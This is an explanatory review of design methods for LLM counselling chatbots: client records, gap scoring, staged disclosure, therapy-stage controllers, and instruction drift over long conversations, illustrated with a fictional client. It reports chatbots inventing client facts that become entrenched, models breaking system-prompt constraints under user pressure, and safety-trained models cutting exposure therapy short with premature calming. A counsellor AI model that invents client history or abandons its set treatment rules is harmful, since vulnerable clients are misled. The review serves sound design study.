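Correction changes or removes an entry when the client contradicts it. It is the hardest step, because the system must notice the contradiction and then decide which version is right. People also change, so if Dana says in March that she never opens the emails and in April that she opens most of them, both statements may be true.

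The results for *DMT-CBT* suggest that a running record helps, although the researchers tested it only on simulated clients. In the test of memory for earlier sessions, both judge models found an error in every reply from a counsellor model with no memory. This is not very surprising, because important omissions counted as errors. The comparison between the running record and notes written after the session is more informative. On a five-point scale for recalling the client's earlier state, one judge gave the record 4.48 and the notes 3.78.

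The ablation removed the whole structured state. The total score on six therapy skills fell from 28.5 to 27.4 out of 36, a bigger drop than when the researchers removed the worksheets or the facial expressions. Scores for keeping the session focused fell from 4.65 to 4.41 out of 6. The structured state appears to cover progress through the stages as well as facts about the client, so the drop can't be attributed to losing those facts alone. The researchers didn't count invented facts in the ablation.

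### Turning gaps into questions

Park and colleagues' chatbot, PsyProbe, goes further by using the empty fields to choose the next question. It is for early counselling, when the counsellor is still exploring the problem. Its record has six fields: the presenting problem, its recent triggers, what keeps it going, long-standing vulnerabilities, protective factors such as supportive friends, and the effect on daily life.

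A model first reads the client's message and fills a field only if it can identify supporting words. Another step then updates the stored version, changing an entry only if there is new evidence. This step may add a reasonable inference only if it sets the marker "is_inferred" to 1. The instructions also forbid diagnostic labels and unsupported claims about causes.

The software then calculates a gap score for each field:

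score = 0.40 × missing + 0.45 × weak evidence + 0.20 × weak source + 0.15 × not updated this turn

Each term is either 0 or 1. The weights add up to 1.20, so the software cuts any higher total down to 1. Park and colleagues chose the weights from pilot observations and advice from a certified counsellor. If Dana has just mentioned her poor sleep, part of her record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Gap score |
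|---|---|---|
| Effect on daily life | Sleeps badly, in her own words, added this turn | 0 |
| Presenting problem | Leaves her manager's emails unopened, in her own words, from an earlier turn | 0.15 |
| What keeps it going | Expects more criticism: an earlier guess with no supporting words | 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80 |
| Long-standing vulnerabilities | Empty | 1.20, cut to 1 |

The guess scores much higher than the facts Dana stated, so the chatbot is more likely to ask about it than to build on it. This is a neat way to allow hypotheses while making sure somebody checks them.

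The empty field scores higher still, which could cause trouble in a structured treatment. The formula has no term for the session goal, so it would favour a question about Dana's past even if today's agenda were her emails. That is reasonable during exploration, but in a later session a developer would have to restrict the fields to those relevant to the goal. Park and colleagues already do something similar by having the chatbot hold back questions about protective factors so that the conversation doesn't turn to solutions too soon.

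After PsyProbe drafts a reply, a critic checks whether it fits the client's last message, repeats an earlier turn or needs a question. The critic can only keep, add, replace or remove the question, and another step makes the change. If the draft said "your last boss fired you, so this must be frightening" and then asked a sensible question, the critic could not delete the false statement. Catching it would take a judge model that compares every claim with the record.

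Park and colleagues tested PsyProbe with 27 people in Korea. Each discussed a personal concern in three sessions of up to 20 minutes: one with PsyProbe running on GPT-4o, one with a GPT model given a simpler counselling prompt, and one with a human counsellor. Questions made up 81.5% of PsyProbe's utterances, compared with 26.3% for the simpler chatbot and 83.0% for the human counsellor. A certified counsellor rated how well each chatbot understood the client's core issue, giving PsyProbe 3.37 out of 5 and the simpler chatbot 1.15.

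Participants were also more willing to continue with PsyProbe (1.19 out of 2) than with the simpler chatbot (0.33), though less willing than with the human (1.59). PsyProbe's empathy score was 3.84 out of 5, barely above the simpler chatbot's 3.77 and well below the human's 4.52. The researchers suspect that simple instructions for reflecting can't produce the variety of human reflections. A stricter ban on inference would probably widen the gap between PsyProbe and the human.

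The ablations provide little evidence about which part of PsyProbe is responsible for its results. The researchers removed one module at a time and measured how closely the replies resembled the human counsellor's. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the full GPT-4o system scored 0.554, compared with 0.548 without the module that fills the fields, 0.547 without the question generator and critic, and 0.543 for the simpler chatbot. These differences are tiny, and a good reply can differ from the counsellor's. The trial with participants tested only the complete system, and none of its measures counted invented client facts.

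### Leaving a fact out of the prompt

Sometimes the system holds a true fact that the counsellor shouldn't use yet. A referral letter might contain something Dana's partner told her doctor, or a clinician might have noted a private hypothesis. The developer can put the fact in the prompt with an instruction not to mention it, or leave it out until Dana brings it up. Pan and colleagues used a timeline constraint for the same purpose, but GPT-5 still had the full profile in its prompt.

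*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) offers a comparison of the two methods in a training system for therapists. GPT-4o mini plays the patient, and the trainee has to earn its trust. One patient, Sam, is a teacher who at first admits only that work is stressful. At the middle level of openness, she can talk about fights with her girlfriend, and at the highest level, she can reveal that she had suicidal thoughts at a barbecue.

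Software scores each of the trainee's messages for empathy and for questions that invite Sam to say more, and adds the scores to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the next set of facts enters the prompt. Until then, those facts are absent from both the prompt and the patient's searchable memory. A trainee who showed no empathy and asked no such questions would need about 150 turns to reach the middle level.

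The researchers took 1,033 messages that clinicians and trainees had written in earlier sessions and replayed them to different versions of the patient. One version was instructed to start guarded and open up as trust grew, but its facts were not controlled. It disclosed sensitive material on 42% of turns and stayed guarded on 17%. The version that released facts in stages disclosed sensitive material on 15% of turns and stayed guarded on 53%.

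This supports leaving facts out, with some reservations. The staged version also had a running measure of the trainee's skill, so it differed in more than the contents of its prompt. The trainees' messages were recordings, so they couldn't react to the new replies. The paper's appendix may also mean that the instructed patient had only the harmless facts in its prompt. If so, it invented its sensitive disclosures, and the result shows a risk of invention rather than leaks.

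Leaving a fact out works only if the developer removes it from every part of the prompt. The other patient, Alex, is grieving for her brother, who died in a car accident. Her fact lists include the accident only at the most open level, but the instruction for the middle level describes Alex mentioning it, which puts the fact in the prompt one level early.

Withholding a fact also can't stop the model from making one up, because it still has the general patterns it learned in training. In the live sessions with the staged patients, a rating model judged 68 replies to be highly sensitive disclosures, and 26 of them came before the system had released its most sensitive facts. Some of those 26 were legitimate, since Alex's bereavement belongs to the middle level and could count as highly sensitive, but others may have been invented.

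The same applies to a counsellor model. If Dana's employment history is missing from the prompt, the model can't leak it, but it can still invent a boss who fired her. Missing detail may make this more likely, since Ni and colleagues found that the queries that led to hallucinations typically lacked detail. A developer can reduce the risk by listing the topic as "not yet discussed", which shows the model that it should ask.

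Withholding facts can also cause harm. If the referral letter reports a recent death in Dana's family but the prompt omits it, the chatbot may cheerfully ask Dana about plans for a family holiday. Omitting a previous suicide attempt could be dangerous. Such facts belong in the prompt, with instructions on how to handle them.

### How an invention becomes a known fact

Dana's first session shows what can happen when the record fails. The chatbot tells her that she is terrified her manager will fire her, just like her last boss did, but it has invented the last boss. She replies, "Yes, I feel sick when I see his name." She is agreeing that she is afraid, and she doesn't correct the invented detail.

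A model then extracts the facts from the conversation. It has a field for relevant history, and the transcript mentions the firing, so it writes "last boss fired her". A rule to leave the field empty when nothing new came up might not prevent this, because the firing was new to the conversation, even though the chatbot introduced it. The software stores the entry without a quotation or the speaker's name.

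Two weeks later, the session goal is to test the thought "he's going to get rid of me". In CBT, the client does this by looking for evidence for and against the thought. The counsellor model checks the record and offers Dana evidence for it, which is that it has happened before. This invented fact now supports the belief she came to examine, and she may finish the exercise more convinced of it.

The new transcript mentions the firing again, this time as part of a therapy exercise. When the software updates the record, two sessions seem to support the entry. A judge model that compared the chatbot's replies with the record would find no error.

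PsyProbe's first extraction step would offer some protection because it reads only the client's message. Dana's sentence supports an entry about feeling sick but doesn't mention a previous boss. A later step uses the recent conversation, so the firing could still be added as an inference. But it would have a marker and no supporting words, so it would receive a high gap score, and the chatbot might ask whether she had ever lost a job.

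If Dana eventually writes, "Nobody has ever fired me," the software should delete the entry saying she was fired and store her denial with its date, so that a later summary of the old transcripts doesn't bring the claim back. It should also find everything that relied on the claim, including the list of evidence, her rating of the thought and any session goal based on them. It can do so only if each conclusion in the record links to the facts behind it.

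Dana may also say nothing, perhaps because she thinks the chatbot means a summer job that ended early or assumes she told it something she has forgotten. Changing entries only when new evidence appears protects true facts from careless rewriting, but here it would also preserve the false one. The chatbot could prevent this by checking important entries with her before using them: "I have a note that your last boss fired you. Is that right?"

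## Tying each reply to a stage of therapy

A counsellor model could have every fact about Dana's emails in its prompt and still offer her sleep tips, because an accurate client record doesn't determine what the chatbot should do next. To prevent this, developers add a stage instruction, a part of the prompt that ties the reply to one phase of the therapy.

In *PsychEval*, a three-stage plan assigned each session a stage in advance. A chatbot with a real client has to choose the stage during the conversation, because nobody knows how many messages Dana will need before she can name the thought that stops her. The stage controller is the part of the system that decides whether to stay in a stage, advance or go back. It can be a few lines of software, a second language model or a sentence in the counsellor model's own prompt.

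### What a stage instruction contains

A complete stage instruction has a name, a goal, permitted and forbidden techniques, and a test for moving on. For Dana's session, a developer might write:

> You are in the stage "finding the automatic thought". The goal is for the client to say, in her own words, what goes through her mind when her manager's email arrives. Ask about the most recent email and reflect her answers briefly. Do not dispute the thought, suggest an exercise or advise her on other problems. Move on when she has stated a thought, not only a feeling, and has agreed that it is the one to work on.

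Naming the therapy stage in the prompt does little to prevent drift by itself, because a model can interpret "assessment" in many ways. Listing the techniques forbidden at that stage helps most, because the list can directly rule out replies such as sleep tips during assessment. The prompt still needs a separate rule that lets the chatbot leave any stage in a crisis.

The test for moving to the next stage is the hardest part to write. A good test names something the client has to say. "When the client is ready" is no use, because a program can't look up readiness in a transcript. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) has clear examples, written for a simulated client that tests other chatbots. Its first stage ends when the counsellor has drawn out at least one reason to change and one obstacle. The second ends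 when a running score of the client's recent statements for and against change reaches 3. Where the client record has fields for each stage, as in *DMT-CBT*, the test can be whether those fields are filled.

Developers also have to choose how much of the treatment to put in the prompt. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot whose counsellor model gets only the current phase's instructions. Most phases end after a set number of turns, but the conversation can't move past the second phase until the system has identified the belief holding the client back. The aim is to avoid making one prompt handle empathy, pacing and progress checks at once.

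### One turn in SuDoSys

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Dialogue System for Mental Health*, built SuDoSys, an early chatbot of this kind. It follows Problem Management Plus, a World Health Organization programme that includes seven steps for dealing with a practical problem. The chatbot works in Chinese and runs on Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model that is now well out of date.

At every turn, software joins four pieces of text into one instruction:

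I = [B(S); T₁, …, T_S; u; R(S)]

S is the number of the current stage. B(S) is a human-written description of the model's job in that stage, including when to move to the next one. T₁ to T_S are the topics for every stage so far, each with an initially empty description that the model fills in. u is the client's latest message, and R(S) is a template for the output.

The model returns updated topics for the current stage, a reply to the client and a number c, which is -1, 0 or 1. The stage controller then applies one rule:

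S := S + c

So -1 takes the conversation back a stage, 0 keeps it where it is and 1 moves it forward. Suppose Dana is using such a system and has reached stage 2, where the client chooses one problem and describes it. The instruction might contain the following:

| Part | Content in Dana's turn |
|---|---|
| B(2) | Help the client choose one problem and say when it occurs. Move on when both are clear. |
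| T₁ | Problems mentioned: unopened emails, poor sleep |
| T₂ | Chosen problem: empty. When it occurs: empty. |
| u | "The emails, I suppose. I leave them until the evening and then I can't face them." |
| R(2) | Spaces for the updated topics, c and the reply |

The model fills in both topics for stage 2, sets c to 1 and writes a reply. The controller calculates 2 + 1 = 3, so the next instruction will contain B(3). If Dana hadn't said when the problem occurs, c should have been 0. If she had brought up a new, bigger problem, setting c to -1 would have reopened the list from stage 1.

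Here the stage controller only adds a number that the counsellor model produced along with the reply, so if the model misunderstands Dana, she will also end up in the wrong stage. The model also writes the reply that closes stage 2 before it receives the instructions for stage 3, which could make the transition awkward.

Errors in the topics can last because SuDoSys lets the model revise only the current stage's topics and keeps the earlier ones in every later instruction as reference. If the model had wrongly written in stage 1 that Dana's last boss fired her, it could correct the entry only by going back to that stage.

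Chen and colleagues compared SuDoSys with the same Qwen2-7B model given a counselling prompt without stages. They had GPT-4 write client profiles from transcripts of 148 real sessions. Another language model played the clients, and GPT-4 rated the conversations from 1 to 5. SuDoSys scored 4.0 for coherence and the model without stages scored 3.8. When 20 students played clients and gave the ratings, the scores were 3.8 for SuDoSys and 3.4 for the model without stages.

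Empathy ratings did not improve: SuDoSys scored 4.1 against 4.2 with the simulated clients and 3.5 against 3.8 with the students. Its professionalism ratings rose by half a point in both tests, perhaps because a list of topics to cover makes a small model sound more businesslike.

The coherence gains are weak evidence that the stages help. Among 20 students, a gap of 0.4 amounts to about eight points in total, and the paper reports no significance tests. SuDoSys added the topic list and the stages together, so the stage rule was never tested alone. A model with the same running notes but no stages might have been just as coherent. The simulated conversations also stopped at 20 turns, fewer than three for each of the seven steps, whereas the real sessions had more than 100.

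### Letting the model name the stage

SuDoSys moves one stage at a time. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o identify the current stage at every turn. Its chatbot, the Interactive Narrative Therapist, uses narrative therapy, which helps people replace a life story dominated by a problem. The four stages are building trust, separating the problem from the person, building a new story from the exceptions to the old one, and reconnecting with important people.

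The stage prompt describes each stage and its goal, names the last stage completed and gives examples. According to the paper, the prompt has explicit rules for moving between stages, but the printed version has no separate test for each move and does not forbid skipping a stage. The prompt also requires the model to justify its choice of stage, but the output format has space only for the stage and a response.

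A second prompt then picks a level of reflection within the stage. For instance, when separating the problem from the person, the chatbot can first give the problem a name and later ask why its effects matter to the client. Finally, software retrieves five example replies by expert therapists, and GPT-4o writes its own reply in that style.

Feng and colleagues tested these parts by adding them one at a time. Twenty people talked to each version for at least 30 minutes and then rated it from 1 to 5 on four aims of narrative therapy. GPT-4o with an ordinary role-playing prompt averaged 2.72. The average was 2.82 with only the stage planner, 2.87 with the reflection levels added, and 3.25 with the expert examples added too.

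This comes close to testing a stage rule alone, and the gain is a tenth of a point. Different people rated each version, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The expert examples seem to have produced most of the improvement.

The stage planner did better on a second measure. Two researchers marked the moments when clients broke with their old story. The more advanced moments, such as describing how they had changed or planning to act differently in future, made up 10.8% of all words with the role-playing prompt, 14.0% with stage planning and 19.4% with the full system. However, the total includes the chatbot's words as well as the client's. In a related comparison, the full system averaged 66 words per reply and the role-playing version 113, so shorter replies alone would have raised the full system's percentage.

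### Fixing the order of the work

Even when the model has the right stage, it can reply in many different ways. During "intervention", it could ask Dana for evidence, teach her about avoidance or plan which email to open first. *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) narrows these options by breaking each stage into actions with a fixed order.

STEPPER is a chatbot made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 6,425 synthetic CBT dialogues. In the first stage, which is meant to identify the automatic thought, every client gets the same list of actions because the problem isn't yet known. Once the thought is clear, the model writes a plan of five to seven actions for that client. For Dana's "he's going to get rid of me", the plan might start with evidence for the thought, go on to evidence against it and end with a more balanced version.

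Before each reply, the model receives the last action and the next one on the list. It writes brief hidden reasoning about whether the client has done enough, then repeats the last action or moves to the next. It cannot skip an action. To teach this, Lee and colleagues discarded training dialogues that left out actions or put them in the wrong order.

The STEPPER paper compares the model with a version trained without plans or actions, using 324 client profiles. GPT-4o played the clients and rated the counsellors from 0 to 6. STEPPER scored 5.01 for keeping the focus of the session, against 4.14 for the other version, and 4.69 against 3.15 for choice of strategy. Their scores for interpersonal skill were much closer, at 5.81 and 5.64.

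The differences are substantial, although the same model played the client and did the judging. They don't show the effect of the stage rule alone, because the researchers removed the plan and the actions together. The actions may well account for most of the gain, since they specify what to do next much more exactly than a stage name does.

The simulated clients also rated their sessions from 1 to 5. Their ratings were lower for feeling stuck with the planned version (1.96 against 2.36) but slightly higher for discomfort (1.79 against 1.63). This is plausible, because being asked for evidence about a painful thought is harder than being told it sounds difficult, and some discomfort is part of CBT.

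### Testing whether a stage is finished

STEPPER relies on its own judgement about when the client has done enough. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, give that decision to a separate controller. They divide a first CBT session into eleven stages, from greeting the client and setting an agenda to reviewing homework and asking for feedback. Each stage has a written goal, and after every client reply the controller calculates a score:

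G = (similarity + entailment) / 2

Similarity measures how close the reply is in meaning to the written goal. Most raw values fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so the software stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. Entailment is a second model's estimate of the probability that the reply implies the goal. The controller needs both because a reply such as "I don't know how I feel" is close in meaning to a report of one's mood but doesn't report a mood.

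The session moves to the next stage when G reaches 0.8. If one of Dana's replies has a raw similarity of 0.6, which becomes 0.75 after stretching, and an entailment of 0.8, then G is 0.775 and she stays in the current stage. With an entailment of 0.9, G would be 0.825 and the session would advance.

This is more transparent than a model's assessment, but it scores each reply separately. If Dana answers half the question in one message and half in the next, neither may reach 0.8, even though a human reader would accept the two together as an answer. To keep a stage from going on indefinitely, the controller also moves to the next one after a fixed number of turns, between two and ten depending on the stage.

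Within a stage, a learned policy picks the counsellor's intention for the next reply. It has seven options:

- support
- encouraging emotional expression
- clarifying
- returning to the stage's goal
- identifying feelings
- identifying unhelpful thoughts
- normalising the client's experience

The prompt then gives GPT-4o mini the stage, its goal, the chosen intention and that intention's limits. A supportive reply, for example, must be brief and contain no advice.

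Zhang and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to prefer actions that earn more reward. The reward depends on how relevant the reply is and how much the client discloses, with a small penalty for long stages. They measure disclosure by counting words such as "I" and mentions of family, work or the past. The policy could therefore earn reward when Dana talks about her childhood during a stage about emails, although the relevance part of the reward counteracts this.

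The researchers compared four ways of running the session, averaging the results over 100 simulated sessions. The goal score is the average G at the end of each stage.

| System | How it handles the stages | Goal score: anxious / depressed clients | Counsellor messages: anxious / depressed clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Protocol | The prompt contains all eleven stages and the model keeps track itself | 0.48 / 0.38 | 50 / 50 |
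| Stage-Prompt | The controller supplies only the current stage | 0.78 / 0.77 | 64.5 / 66 |
| DeepSAGE with random intentions | As above, plus an intention picked at random | 0.77 / 0.77 | 50.9 / 51.2 |
| DeepSAGE | As above, with the learned policy picking the intention | 0.85 / 0.84 | 46.1 / 47.6 |

The first two rows come closest to testing stage control alone, because both systems used GPT-4o mini and the same eleven stages, and neither had a policy for choosing intentions. The large gap between them suggests that developers shouldn't put a whole treatment manual in the prompt and expect the model to keep track of the current stage.

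The comparison still gives the controller an advantage. G is both the score and the rule for moving on, so systems with the controller keep working on a stage until G is high or time runs out, whereas Full-Protocol had no such target. Zhang and colleagues also stopped Full-Protocol at 50 messages. Its average of exactly 50 means that every session reached the limit, while Stage-Prompt sessions ran for about 65.

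The limits for Stage-Prompt's eleven stages add up to 67 turns. If a turn is one exchange, Stage-Prompt used nearly all of them, so it probably left many stages because it had reached the turn limit. Adding a random intention cut about 14 messages with little change in the score, perhaps because it stopped the model from repeating the same kind of question.

The learned policy scored about 0.07 to 0.08 higher than random choice. Its advantage over Stage-Prompt is clear for anxious clients. For depressed clients, the difference is reported as non-significant in the main text but significant in the appendix.

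### Choosing single moves

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) leaves out stages and sorts therapists' replies into ten moves, including asking a question, reflecting, setting a goal, explaining how something works and practising a skill. Five licensed psychologists tested the scheme by labelling transcripts. The researchers then had three 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, write the therapist's next reply at each point in real therapy transcripts.

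Questions appeared in 64% of the models' replies and 27% of the therapists'. In one session, a client who was avoiding a decision about pay rates agreed to go back to it, and the therapist asked the client to imagine having just announced the new rates. Of the models' 18 replies, 16 were only requests for more information.

Scholich and colleagues found the opposite, that chatbots asked too few questions. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Baldo and colleagues told their models to write at most two sentences, do one thing per reply, explore issues in depth and not rush to wrap up. A model that follows those rules will ask a lot of questions.

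The researchers offered the ten moves as tools, which are functions that a model can call. The model had to call at least one before replying. When the models were not given the moves, their use of each move differed from the therapists' by an average of 7.83 percentage points. Putting descriptions of the moves in the system prompt reduced this only to 7.28, but offering the moves as tools reduced it to 4.18. When the models had four attempts at each reply, at least one matched the therapist's move 63% of the time with the tools and 55% without them.

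The small effect of the descriptions is discouraging for anyone who relies on prompts. But the tools also made the model choose a move before writing, and the prompt version apparently didn't. A developer could add that step to the prompt by asking the model to name its move first.

The study did not test a stage rule, so the models could choose any move at any time. Baldo and colleagues also stress that resembling human therapists doesn't prove that a reply is good. Stages might still be needed, because the models continued exercises that a therapist had started but rarely started one themselves. When they led whole sessions with simulated clients, skill practice made up 0.3% of their moves without the tools and 1.9% with them, compared with 8.3% for therapists in the real transcripts.

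A stage rule could decide when the exercise should begin and leave the choice of moves to the model. *CCD-CBT* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its control model, which has a separately trained component for each of four phases, either gives the counsellor model its next strategy or starts the next phase.

### Moving on too early

A client's words can meet the test for completing a stage before the client has done the work of that stage. Dana might write, "I suppose he'll get rid of me, whatever." The controller detects a stated thought and moves to the next stage, so the next reply asks her for evidence against something she has barely considered. Feng and colleagues warn that moving too fast can lose the client's trust. *EmoStage* (2025) has the model infer the phase of counselling before it replies, likewise to avoid premature advice, which can provoke resistance or end the session.

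Six experts who reviewed 18 of DeepSAGE's conversations noticed that some moved towards solutions before the counsellor had properly reflected the client's feelings.

One simple safeguard is to set a minimum length for a stage. In *Structure Matters* (2026), software keeps the chatbot in the stage about emotions for at least two user messages. But two uninformative messages would satisfy that rule, so it works best alongside a test of what the client has said.

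Simulated clients that agree to every plan can hide a chatbot's tendency to rush. The simulated client in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* ends the conversation if the counsellor asks for next steps or a commitment three times in either of the first two stages, so a chatbot that rushes fails the test.

### Getting stuck

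A stricter test should stop clients from moving to the next stage too early, but it can also keep them stuck in one. Zhang and colleagues tried different pass marks for G. At 0.6, the turn limit never had to force a move. At 0.8, the mark they chose, it forced 39% of moves, and at 0.9 it forced 67%. Sessions also grew from about 53 messages to 123. If the pass mark is too high, the turn limit moves clients on before they have finished the work, which is what the test was meant to prevent.

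If a session ends before a stage is finished, the system should at least record that stage so that the next session can begin with it, as *PsychEval* does with unfinished goals.

A chatbot can also get stuck by repeating work the client has finished. In one example that Lee and colleagues used to train STEPPER, a client has already given evidence against a negative thought. In the rejected reply, the chatbot asks for evidence again, while in the preferred one it asks for another way of looking at the situation. Pairs like this train the model to detect when an action is complete, which an instruction to follow the order does not do on its own.

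A therapist sometimes needs to return to an earlier stage. Halfway through testing the thought "he's going to get rid of me", for example, Dana may realise that she is really afraid of looking stupid in front of her colleagues, so the exercise is now about the wrong thought. SuDoSys can go back with a c of -1, and the Interactive Narrative Therapist can select any stage. DeepSAGE only moves forward, and STEPPER can only repeat an action or go on to the next.

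### The right stage and the wrong work

Suppose the controller correctly puts Dana in the stage for testing her thought, and the counsellor model writes, "That sounds exhausting. You're obviously good at your job, and I'm sure he values you." The reply is kind and on topic, but it reassures Dana instead of helping her test the thought, and it makes two claims that the chatbot can't support.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes a more serious case in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The client recounts the traumatic memory in detail and then discusses it with the therapist. A model that switches to calming techniques too soon cuts the recounting short, which undermines the part of the treatment that is supposed to help. The model could still score well for empathy and fluency.

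Most of the tests above would miss this. The SuDoSys ratings cover coherence, professionalism, empathy and authenticity, but not whether the reply did the work of its stage. DeepSAGE's goal score depends on what the simulated client says. The client's prompt includes the name of the current stage, so the client could give a suitable answer even to a poor question.

*Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026), which describes simulated couples for training therapists, uses one measure to check whether the controller assigned the right stage under its own rules and another to check whether each reply fits that stage. The same method would suit a counsellor model. Reviewers could first compare the stage label with the transcript, then read the reply without the label and say which stage it belongs to. If the label was right but reviewers thought the reassurance Dana received was a greeting or a goodbye,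 the developer would know that the instruction had failed.

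## Why instructions weaken in long conversations

A stage instruction that keeps the chatbot on the topic of Dana's emails at her fifth message may fail by her fiftieth, even though its wording hasn't changed. The model processes the instruction as part of the text it is continuing, not as an order. Training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt but doesn't guarantee that it will.

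Each reply depends on the conversation so far as well as the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt has 300 words and each exchange adds 100. The prompt makes up three quarters of the text after one exchange, but only about 6% after 50. By then, much more text besides the rules can affect the reply, although a small share of the text doesn't necessarily mean a small influence.

Some of that material comes from the chatbot. If it answers Dana's remark about poor sleep with tips, and she politely asks whether tea counts as caffeine, the transcript starts to look like a conversation about sleep. The chatbot is then likely to give more sleep advice, even if the prompt forbids it.

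### Measured effects and proposed causes

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) describes drift within eight rounds of conversation in models that are now old. The researchers looked for the cause in attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier piece of text counts towards the next word. They measured a decline in attention to the system prompt as the conversation went on. This decline is a plausible cause of the drift, but the causal link is a hypothesis.

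Newer models can break instructions that they can still restate, so forgetting is a poor explanation for their drift. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on research briefs with strict constraints. Over six turns, scripted user messages pressed the models to make their proposals more novel or add another component. When asked, the models restated the constraints with about 97% accuracy, but many of their proposals no longer met them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, GPT-5.4 stretched or broke a constraint in 8% of its final proposals and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93%. A stricter judge model found failures in at least 42% of each model's proposals.

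Pressure from the user reduced adherence more than the number of turns did. On a 0-to-4 scale, adherence was about 0.3 points lower under pressure than when the user just wrote "Continue" each time. A client can apply similar pressure without meaning to. If Dana keeps asking, "Can't you just tell me what to do?", the chatbot may give her advice even though it could still quote its rule against doing so.

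Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its later answers worse. They used conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit to one of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by only 0.027 on average. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference to the gain, so the shorter context can't explain the gain.

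The average effect is small, but some individual effects are large. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. Most replacements had no effect, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been luck, since there were about six attempts per conversation. Still, the finding fits the idea that a few bad replies cause most of the harm.

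An early guess may well be such a reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, with the information given either in one message or in pieces. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too soon and then rely on that answer after new information arrived. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

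Counselling clients also reveal their situation in pieces, so the same thing could happen if a chatbot decides in the second message that Dana fears dismissal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause, attributing the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. Both accounts are reasons for a counselling chatbot to ask before assuming.

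A model may also drift back to its default manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed three models to be cold or sarcastic and followed them for 100 turns. The models moved back towards their usual style, and the cold ones became warmer. A counsellor model told to withhold reassurance while Dana tests a thought could similarly start to offer it.

The default assistant character may not be stable either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks movement away from this character. Models moved away from it particularly often in conversations with vulnerable users, which is worrying for counselling.

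Drift sometimes happens because the prompt was unclear from the start. In the agent simulations of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to a goal when the system prompt was vague, but kept to it consistently when the prompt stated the requirement explicitly. A developer who sees drift should check the wording of the rule before blaming the length of the conversation.

### CALM-IT and the effect of tracking the conversation

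In *CALM-IT*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation length in simulated motivational interviewing. They built 686 client profiles from anonymised Reddit posts about mental health and matched each to a real person's answers on a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. Four systems then held sessions with every client at target lengths of 30, 50 and 100 turns, which gave 8,232 transcripts. A DeepSeek-V3 model wrote both sides of the conversation.

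Before each reply, the full CALM-IT system updates its summary of the session and its estimates of the client's background, emotion, readiness for change, current goal and rapport with the counsellor. It also checks whether the conversation has become repetitive. If so, it chooses a way to change direction, such as summarising and asking what matters most. Otherwise it chooses an ordinary technique, such as a reflection. The model writes three possible replies, and software selects the one that best resembles counsellors' replies in real sessions.

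The researchers compared this system with a version that doesn't track the state of the conversation and with two earlier systems, KMI and CAMI+STAR. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. Effectiveness is how far the session increased the client's readiness to change and progress towards the goal. Goal alignment is how coherently the conversation moved towards that goal.

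| System | Effectiveness | Goal alignment | Sessions that reached 30 / 50 / 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-IT with tracking | 4.45 | 4.73 | 100% / 99.7% / 99.7% |
| CALM-IT without tracking | 2.86 | 3.89 | 96.9% / 90.2% / 77.7% |
| KMI | 4.27 | 4.60 | 99.9% / 99.9% / 99.6% |
| CAMI+STAR | 1.19 | 2.13 | 96.6% / 95.1% / 91.4% |

The chatbot was about 56% more effective with tracking than without, but its empathy score was only slightly higher, at 4.88 compared with 4.68.

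The gap between sessions with and without tracking widened as conversations grew longer. Between 30 and 100 turns, the scores for the conversation as a whole fell by an average of 1.19% with tracking and 8.48% without it. More than a fifth of the sessions without tracking also ended before they reached 100 turns. An 8% decline is noticeable but much smaller than the overall difference in effectiveness, so most of the benefit of tracking can't come from preventing decline after turn 30.

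KMI doesn't track the conversation in this way, yet its effectiveness score was only slightly below that of the full system. But its scores for the whole conversation fell by 7.05% as sessions grew longer. Tracking may therefore matter more for stability than for the quality of a short session.

The simulated client may account for some of CALM-IT's advantage. CALM-IT tracks both the client's state and the counsellor's estimate of it, and the comparison version appears to drop both. In the full system, the simulated client is instructed not to return to an earlier stage of readiness unless the last exchange was clearly unhelpful, and it may move forward after a good reply. These rules favour progress, which the effectiveness score rewards. A fairer ablation would keep the client the same and remove only the counsellor's tracking.

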